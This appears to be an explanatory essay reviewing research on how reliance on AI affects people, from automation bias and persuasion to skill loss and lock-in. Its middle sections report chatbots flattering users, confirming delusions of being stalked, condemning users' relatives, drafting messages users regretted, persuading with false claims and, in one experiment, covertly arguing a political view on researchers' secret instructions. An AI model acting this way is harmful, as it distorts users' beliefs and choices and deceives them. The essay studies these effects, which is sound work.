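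Another approach, cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think before they can accept a system's answer. They might have to answer first, or wait before they see the advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that, for one-off decisions, such designs reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, three forcing designs all failed, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, such people were also more likely to follow a chatbot's mistakes.

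People tend to dislike designs that force them to think. In work by Buçinca and colleagues, the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Asking them about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance without adding to mental effort, though not on every measure. But participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed, so a company that chose between the two designs by asking its customers would probably pick the less effective one.

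Showing people a chatbot's uncertainty has had mixed results. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes evidence that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." can lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, though the effect depends on the wording. Bo and colleagues tested three changes to the chatbot's advice. One added a sentence reminding people to verify it. Another highlighted words that the model had generated with high uncertainty. The third gave the reasoning but left people to work out which answer it supported. The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the LSAT questions.

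| Kind of advice | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

All three changes made people follow wrong advice less often on the LSAT questions, but none significantly improved their final accuracy. Highlighting and implicit answers also seem to have made people reject more good advice, although those differences could be due to chance. Only the reminder clearly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and it did not do so when they guessed the number of beans. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

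However, people found all three versions less helpful than ordinary advice. On the bean task, implicit answers nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first guess. Highlighting made the advice seem less accurate and left people feeling less confident.

These drawbacks matter more as AI improves. Suppose a person and an AI disagree 100 times and the AI is right 90 times. If highlighting had the same effects as on the LSAT questions, it would stop the person from accepting about two wrong answers but also about 13 right ones. The same caution does much less damage when the AI is wrong half the time, as in the experiment.

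It would be better to make people suspicious only when they should be. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of this with 72 doctors trained in AI, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

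The ratings came from three other AI models, which could recognise errors that the researchers had planted. They might be worse at spotting ChatGPT's own mistakes, because they may make some of the same ones. Trusting the traffic light also doesn't make a doctor much better at judging medical advice herself, and she could follow a green light on a wrong diagnosis just as she might have followed ChatGPT.

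## Does talking with AI distort people's beliefs, choices and attachments?

Many questions people ask chatbots have no answer that a researcher could mark right or wrong. A woman who quarrels with her sister over their mother's care might ask a chatbot whether her sister is manipulative, and she may never find out whether its reply was fair. The evidence suggests that seriously worrying conversations of this kind are rare and that users often invite them, but researchers seldom know what happened afterwards.

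### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions go against her values. Each of these could happen to the woman in the quarrel. The chatbot might wrongly convince her that her sister wants their mother's money. It might lead her to put winning the argument above keeping the family together, although she cares more about the family. Or it might write an angry message that she sends and later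 regrets.

This definition describes a loss of autonomy more than a loss of skill. Someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense, because she can still see the world accurately and act on her values.

A transcript rarely shows what a user values or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. By this standard, a good doctor also has the potential to disempower a patient, because she controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, even though she does the patient no harm.

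One AI model screened out conversations where distortion was hardly relevant, such as routine coding help. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. The table gives the rates of severe potential from Anthropic's summary of the study, and how many cases a day those rates would imply for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

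| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate | Conversations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | about 76,000 |
| Value judgements | The user says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | about 48,000 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life | 1 in 6,000 | about 17,000 |

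A rare event can therefore happen tens of thousands of times a day. But this is a count of conversations, so a user who returns to the same grievance every evening would be counted many times. Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently from Claude.

Rare events are hard to count accurately, too. Claude's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time, but that measure would count rating a moderate case as severe as agreement. If Claude wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 5,000 as severe, these mistakes would account for about 20,000 of the 76,000. The screening step also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the count too low.

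The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5% of those about health and about society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of use, the figure was below 1%. The overall rate therefore understates the risk for people who mainly talk to a chatbot about their relationships.

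### What happened in these conversations

Claude usually risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily. Users shared a suspicion, most often about what another person was thinking, and built on it after Claude endorsed it. In some severe cases, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to claims that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking the user. In other conversations, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote complete romantic messages and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them.

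Users generally asked for this help and rarely pushed back. Anthropic describes the pattern as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude going along with it. This differs from the usual picture of manipulation, in which the AI has an aim of its own.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. Severe attachment to the AI appeared in about one in 1,200, severe dependence in one in 2,500, and treating the AI as a supreme authority in one in 3,900. Conversations with more severe factors more often had the potential to disempower the user. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, users seemed to have no other working source of support, so advising them to talk to a friend might not help much.

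Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In about one in 2,100 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In about one in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

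The true figures could be higher, because few people return to tell a chatbot about their regrets, or lower, because nobody interviewed the users to check. The transcripts also can't show what would have happened without Claude. The woman's best friend might also have told her that her sister was manipulative, and might have known even less about the quarrel.

### Why flattery is hard to get rid of

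In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, partly because the researchers counted regret as one sign of this. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, probably because they had not noticed anything wrong. Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a conversation did someone good, so the gains in agency that daily users report also call for caution.

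Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They increased even within personal subjects, so a shift from coding to relationships can't fully explain the trend, but a change in what people choose to rate might. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 500 are complaints about errors. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200, the same 50 conversations rise from 5% of the sample to about 7%. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that users may have become more comfortable talking about their troubles.

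AI models tend to flatter users and agree with them too much, which is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and others, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. It also provides the most direct evidence of sycophancy's effects, from two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were keener to use it again.

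Because the researchers assigned the models at random, these experiments show that flattery caused the change, which the Claude transcripts cannot show. But the experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether their relationships suffered.

If people prefer flattery, a company that trains its models on user ratings may produce more of it. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it was too flattering, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores Claude's possible replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring answers neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much.

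Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but that this alone will not solve the problem, because some users let the AI judge for them even when it doesn't flatter them.

### Can AI change people's minds?

Sycophancy strengthens users' existing beliefs, but chatbots can also argue users out of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

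| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching did not significantly improve debaters' results, even though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The AI seems to win by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

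AI could also get people to act. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

People can be persuaded without losing autonomy. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. For example, someone who changes her view on pensions because of a good argument has still decided for herself.

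But Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were poor at inspecting the reasons. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people hardly noticed when the AI was making things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this directly with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. AI models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and they were not consistently more persuasive when arguing against it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the damage. The effect on people's beliefs depends heavily on the instructions developers give their models, which users usually cannot see.

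These effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

AI persuades well in other experiments too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no sign of such persuasive power in real politics. One possible reason is that researchers pay people to have persuasive conversations they would not otherwise have.

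Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks to become familiar with it and then for another eight. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

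The hidden arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive three-question scale, the hidden arguments had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The main difficulty was finding occasions to bring up basic income. The researchers chose the topic because it relates to everyday worries about work and money, and after the first five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. When it did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep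 using it.

The gap between 1 point and 21 is partly due to timing. Researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the day before the survey, the effect of hidden arguments on those who received them was about two-fifths that of the open conversation. This is a rough estimate from a small part of the sample, but the 21 points would probably also have shrunk a great deal over time, as the effects in the British experiments did.

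Still, the experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could covertly change millions of people's views by slipping arguments into unrelated chats. It is weaker evidence about subjects that users raise themselves. Earlier in the same project, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

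A hidden slant therefore seems more dangerous when the user asks for advice, as the woman did about her sister. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, so a political operator would have few chances to steer people. But a chatbot that is too quick to condemn relatives could influence users every time they asked about a quarrel.

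Small political effects can still matter. If two million voters in a state used the same chatbot, a shift of 1 percentage point would move 20,000 people, enough to decide a very close referendum. But voters' views on a well-known candidate would probably be harder to change than their views on basic income. Outside auditors could also catch a company shifting users' views this way by regularly sending its chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

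### Loneliness and attachment

Some people come to need the conversations themselves. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known trial of this, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic.

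On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes.

The most widely quoted finding is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these changes. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone lonelier and also led her to talk to ChatGPT more.

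The comparison between text and voice is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although these advantages faded among heavy users. This is surprising, since one might expect a human-sounding voice to create more attachment. However, participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

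Trials that compare chatbot users with people who don't use one have found little lasting effect, good or bad. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. The trial was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained use, neither of which found lasting benefits for psychological or social health.

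Short-term relief is better established. According to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), experiments suggest that talking to an AI companion can temporarily reduce loneliness, particularly when people feel heard. The paper also describes research in which lonely people turned to AI companions and then grew more disconnected from other people with continued use.

These findings are hard to interpret because lonely people may seek out chatbots. Suppose lonely people score 8 on a ten-point loneliness scale and everyone else scores 4. If only lonely people use a companion chatbot, and it lowers their score to 7, users will still score three points higher than non-users in a survey, even though the chatbot has helped them.

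Following people over time helps with this problem. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app heavily at the start tended to still use it heavily later, and this continued heavy use was associated with lower well-being, even after accounting for their well-being a year earlier. Spending less time with other people in person seemed to explain much of the link.

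The link was weak, though. Using the app one standard deviation more intensively was associated with well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact with others. The second survey also measured app use and time with people at the same time, so some users might have lost touch with friends for other reasons and then turned to the app. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and they may have been doing better or worse than those who did.

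Averages can also hide people who are both helped and harmed. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group that researchers called "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but showed more signs of problematic use. It also reports that users of the companion app Replika felt intense loss when the company changed or ended their relationships with its chatbots.

### Scoring chatbots on human agency

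Developers could look for such problems before releasing a model. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency, using 500 invented messages for each kind.

| Behaviour | What the test message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | A choice in which the user puts an unusual value above money or another ordinary benefit | 42% |
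| Correct misinformation | A paragraph with one false statement | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | A plea for the AI to make a major life decision | 39% |
| Encourage learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the AI become, say, the user's boyfriend | 33% |
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that leaves out crucial information | 24% |

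Another AI model graded the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for every fault. On the learning test, for example, a reply lost seven points for giving away the answer and four for not asking guiding questions, so a reply with both faults scored zero.

No company's models did well at everything. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but did worst at respecting unusual values, with an average of 25%. The models from xAI were the best at correcting misinformation and the worst at leaving important decisions to the user. Newer models were not always better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94% on social boundaries, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13%. Current models may do better or worse, since all 25 models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

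Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to mark some of the replies. The AI marker's scores agreed more closely with the people's average than individual people's scores agreed with one another. This supports using an AI to do the marking, but also shows how much people disagree about what supporting agency means. A woman who has thought for months about leaving her job might want a frank opinion, but a chatbot would lose points for giving her one.

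The scores also leave out most of what mattered in the Claude transcripts, because each test consists of one message and one reply, while the worst cases of distorted belief developed over dozens of exchanges. A chatbot that declines to be someone's boyfriend on the first evening might agree on the tenth. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. A company could raise its score by training a model to ask unnecessary questions.

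A newer benchmark, MIT Media Lab's *The Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, uses longer conversations. It tested ten leading models in 48,540 conversations with simulated adults and teenagers. The models showed helpful behaviour in 69% of evaluations but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53%, and their most common weakness was in supporting users' learning and agency.

Simulated users, however, cannot grow lonely or regret sending a message. To find out whether a high-scoring chatbot is better for people, researchers would have to randomly assign real users to high- and low-scoring versions and follow them for months.

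## Could dependence on AI become irreversible?

A company or government that regrets handing its work to AI may find it much harder to stop than a person who regrets asking a chatbot a question and can close the app. That difficulty could make the mistake more damaging.

The harm from depending on AI can be minor or catastrophic, depending on how quickly people can end that dependence. Suppose an insurance company lets AI settle all its claims, and a fault starts costing customers £1 million a week. If staff can take over within four weeks, customers lose about £4 million. If the company needs two years to hire and train people, they lose about £104 million. If nobody can take over, the losses continue until the fault ends.

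### What lock-in requires

Several obstacles could keep the insurer from going back. Its experienced claims assessors may have left, leaving nobody to train new ones. It might have to hire hundreds of people and rebuild its software around them. Rivals that kept using AI could charge less and take its customers. There may be no authority able to order all insurers to go back at once.

Each of these obstacles is usually manageable on its own. A rich company can pay to go back, and a regulator can protect it from being undercut by making every insurer do the same. Lost expertise is harder to fix, because neither money nor a legal order can produce an experienced assessor quickly. But if other companies still employ assessors, those assessors can train new ones.

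The danger is greatest when the obstacles occur together. No authority above competing countries could order them all to give up AI, which is one reason competition is central to the argument about gradual disempowerment. A government might also lose the ability to order a change if an AI decided which options its members saw, as in RAND's model.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a loss of human agency as permanent only if humanity loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. This could happen while people are alive and prosperous. Delegation to AI is not enough by itself, because people may still have the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Evidence that people rely heavily on AI therefore doesn't show that they could not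 stop.

### How shared knowledge could run down

Expertise could disappear even if everyone uses AI sensibly. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to describe how this might happen.

People in the model need both general knowledge and an understanding of their own situation to make a good decision. An investor, for example, needs to know how shares and bonds work and when she will want her money. Studying teaches her about both. She benefits directly from understanding her own situation, but what she adds to general knowledge mostly helps other people. Similarly, a programmer who fixes a rare bug gets a working system, while a public explanation of the fix mainly helps programmers who meet the bug later.

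Suppose an AI agent can tell the investor which fund suits her. She has less reason to study, so she adds less to the knowledge that everyone shares. Her choice is reasonable because her own contribution was always tiny, but if millions of people do the same, that shared knowledge shrinks.

In a simplified form, the model has three equations. The first gives *Y*, how precisely a person knows her own situation:

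*Y* = *b* + *e* + *a*

Here *b* is what she knows to begin with, *e* is her effort at learning and *a* is the accuracy of the AI's advice. *X* is the precision of the community's general knowledge. A function *G* turns precision into the probability of being close enough to the truth. If a decision is worth 1 when she gets both parts right and nothing otherwise, her average benefit *U* is:

*U* = *G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − cost of effort

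She chooses the effort that maximizes *U*. Better AI advice leads her to put in less effort, because extra precision about her own situation adds less and less. Greater general knowledge leads her to put in more, because it makes understanding her own situation more useful.

The last equation gives the general knowledge that the next generation inherits:

next *X* = 1 ÷ [1 ÷ (*X* + *ne*) + *s*]

The size of the community that shares its knowledge is *n*, and *s* measures how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Suppose the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is 4, people's learning adds 1, and *s* is 0.05. The next generation also inherits 4, because new learning exactly replaces what has gone out of date. If AI halves learning, the next generation inherits about 3.7. The stock would eventually settle at about 2.9 if learning fell no further, but it does fall further,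 because people with less general knowledge have less reason to learn.

The table shows where the model settles in the long run if *b* is 0.5, *n* is 10, *s* is 0.1 and effort costs *e*²/2.

| Accuracy of AI advice (*a*) | Chance of getting the general part right | Chance of getting one's own situation right | Chance of getting both right | Average benefit, after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
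| 0 (no AI) | 96% | 63% | 60% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 86% | 89% | 76% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 63% | 98% | 61% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 29% | 99.9% | 29% | 0.29 |

Moderately accurate AI makes people much better off than no AI, while very accurate AI makes them worse off, because they know almost everything about their own situations but too little about the world to use that knowledge. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot".

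In this example, general knowledge shrinks smoothly as AI improves. But in the model it can instead collapse suddenly if people's effort is so sensitive to rewards that a 1% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than 4%. In that case, a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge can sustain it, but one that starts below a tipping point loses it all over time. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Beyond a critical level of accuracy, general knowledge eventually disappears however much the community started with.

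### What drives the result

The model by Acemoglu and colleagues assumes that advice about someone's own situation is worthless without general knowledge. Their example is a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease. However, a patient can benefit from the right tablet without understanding the disease. If an AI combines general and personal knowledge in one reliable recommendation, people can know very little and still decide well. They would then depend heavily on the AI but would not suffer the loss of welfare that the model predicts.

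In the basic model, AI also adds nothing to general knowledge. This is already untrue in mathematics, where AI systems can find new proofs and computers can check them. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI makes its own discoveries. General knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. In another version, AI also helps people pool what they know. If this benefit grows fast enough as AI improves, it can outweigh the loss of effort. The danger is therefore greater in fields where discoveries are slow or expensive to check, such as education policy, than in mathematics.

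Another assumption is that people learn for their own benefit and add to general knowledge only as a by-product. Real societies also pay researchers and teachers to produce and spread it, and could pay them more if everyone else studied less. Training requirements help too. In professions that have them, AI would erode shared knowledge but not eliminate it, according to the MIT Stone Center.

The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't estimate whether effort in any real profession is sensitive enough for a collapse. Its most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Activity there has fallen as people have turned to chatbots, and Wikipedia shows a similar pattern on topics that ChatGPT covers well. This supports the claim that private help can reduce public contributions, but it doesn't show that programmers collectively know less,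 since others may have already answered some of the missing questions.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator in their model could prevent collapse by making AI advice less accurate. If general knowledge had run low, the regulator would first block the advice so that people had to learn for themselves, then allow it with a permanent limit on its accuracy. This would be hard to defend in medicine, where patients would receive deliberately worse advice now for the sake of patients decades later.

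Better sharing of knowledge, by contrast, always makes people better off in the model, and it raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes unavoidable. But the returns diminish, since in very large communities each tenfold increase in size raises that limit by only about the same amount.

### Why one company may not go back alone

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to explain why people might keep delegating to AI even when they would all prefer to stop. Suppose two accounting firms use AI to prepare reports, and each can either check the results carefully or send them out unchecked. The table shows illustrative profits, with the first firm's profit first.

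| | Second firm checks | Second firm doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| First firm checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First firm doesn't check | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first firm earns one more by not checking, whatever the second firm does. The same is true for the second firm, so both stop checking and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept checking. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

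The firms may also become used to the same software and find it expensive to switch. Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in". As more people delegate, errors spread and fewer people can spot them, but each person still gains by working the way everyone else does.

A regulator could change this outcome by fining a firm 2 for every period in which it sent out unchecked reports. Not checking would then earn 2 instead of 4 when the other firm checked, and 0 instead of 2 when it didn't, so checking would be the better choice in both cases. Hila describes a similar outcome in which institutions set standards for checking work and recording where it came from. In another outcome Hila describes, enough careful users remain to prevent complete lock-in even without such rules.

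The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often real companies face this dilemma. The profits in its game also depend on customers being unable to easily tell checked work from unchecked work. If unchecked reports led to obvious mistakes, the careful firm might win customers. The game is therefore a better fit for work whose faults take years to appear than for work that customers can judge quickly.

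### Signs of growing dependence

The clearest evidence of fast delegation comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks assigned to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of the time at writing code that serves models to users, but did far better at monitoring training runs.

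A doubling in seven months shows that AI could soon do much of the work in one important field. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the agents might do worse on the rest. The figures also don't show who decides what to research, or whether the researchers could still do the tasks themselves. OpenAI says people remain central to AI development. A better test of lock-in would be to withdraw the agents from some teams for a month and see which projects stopped.

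Going back to working without AI seems to be getting harder. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. Researchers who have organised their work around that much help would probably get much less done without it, even if they had lost none of their own skills.

The share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't show whether the company could manage without AI. Claude writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, but if engineers have reviewed every change and can repair the system by hand, Anthropic could manage without Claude, though more slowly. A company where AI wrote only half the code could be more dependent if nobody understood that half.

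US unemployment was low in November 2026, at 4.0%, although HRD America reported that the number of jobs fell by 6,000. Employers still need most workers, which fits Dean Ball's observation that AI has displaced people more slowly than many expected. Workers who are hard to replace can still strike or resign, so the figures are mild evidence against a general loss of bargaining power so far.

They are less reassuring about expertise. In November the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and AI is only one possible cause. But a profession can lose its experts this way. If 400 of its 10,000 members retire each year and employers hire only 100 beginners, it will have 7,000 members after ten years and 4,000 after twenty. Acemoglu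 and colleagues cite a model by Ide in which automating entry-level work slows long-term growth because beginners no longer learn unwritten knowledge from experts.

Employment figures, however, cannot measure whether people have lost control. People can lose power while still employed, like the councillors whose shortlist an AI drew up. A country could also automate half its jobs while voters kept firm control of the rules.

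### Keeping skills in the cockpit and at sea

Aviation has had decades to deal with the same problem, since autopilots do most of the flying on a typical airline journey. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The pilots lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the crew had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude.

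Some skills fade faster than others. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes research by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler in which airline pilots largely kept their physical flying skills, but the mental skills that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was, got worse. A short practice session at the controls would therefore miss much of what pilots lose.

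Airlines and regulators have responded by training pilots for automation failures in simulators and encouraging them to fly by hand when it is safe. They have kept the autopilot, which makes most flights safer. This works partly because regulators can impose the same training on every airline, so no company gains by skipping it. Pilots also have to pass regular tests, which reveal lost skills before an emergency.

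The US Navy let a skill lapse and then brought it back. In the late 1990s, the Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) because satellite navigation was much easier. It restored some teaching in 2015, largely because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites.

The Navy faced none of the main obstacles to going back. The lessons were cheap, and officers could keep using satellites every day, so the Navy gave up no advantage over its rivals. Its commanders could simply order the change. Others had also kept the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy, for example, had never stopped teaching it, because its graduates needed it for their licensing exam. The old textbooks still worked because the stars had not changed.

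Taking work back from AI could be much harder. Suppose a power company lets AI redesign its grid every few months for 20 years. Engineers who remember the old grid would not know how to run the new one, and no textbook would describe it. To be able to take over again, the company would have to keep its engineers learning about the grid as it changed.

Park and colleagues also model how individuals lose skills. In their model, a person's ability grows with practice and fades as she delegates to AI, and she delegates more as the AI's lead over her widens. In their simulations, ability falls sharply once AI reaches about 85% of the level of the best human experts. Requiring the simulated people to do 20% of their tasks without AI leaves them with 92% more ability than in the baseline simulation. Occasional AI failures also help, because they force people to practise.

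The model predicts that lost skills are almost impossible to recover largely because it assumes that people learn slowly when they know little. In the model, someone with half of a skill relearns it about 25 times as fast as someone with none. But every child starts out unable to read, and most learn within a few years because somebody teaches them. A skill is much harder to recover when nobody is left who can teach it.

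The evidence behind the model's numbers is also thin. For example, the researchers treat the lower exam scores of Turkish students who practised with ChatGPT-like software as a loss of ability over four sessions, but those students had learned less rather than forgotten what they knew. The 20% figure is therefore not a reliable target, although the precedents from aviation and the Navy support the general idea of regular practice without the system.

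### Does the law keep a way back open?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject its output, stop it safely and watch for automation bias in themselves. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

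These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Any delay could make dependence harder to reverse, because organisations may dismiss their experienced staff before the law requires anyone to oversee the systems that replace them.

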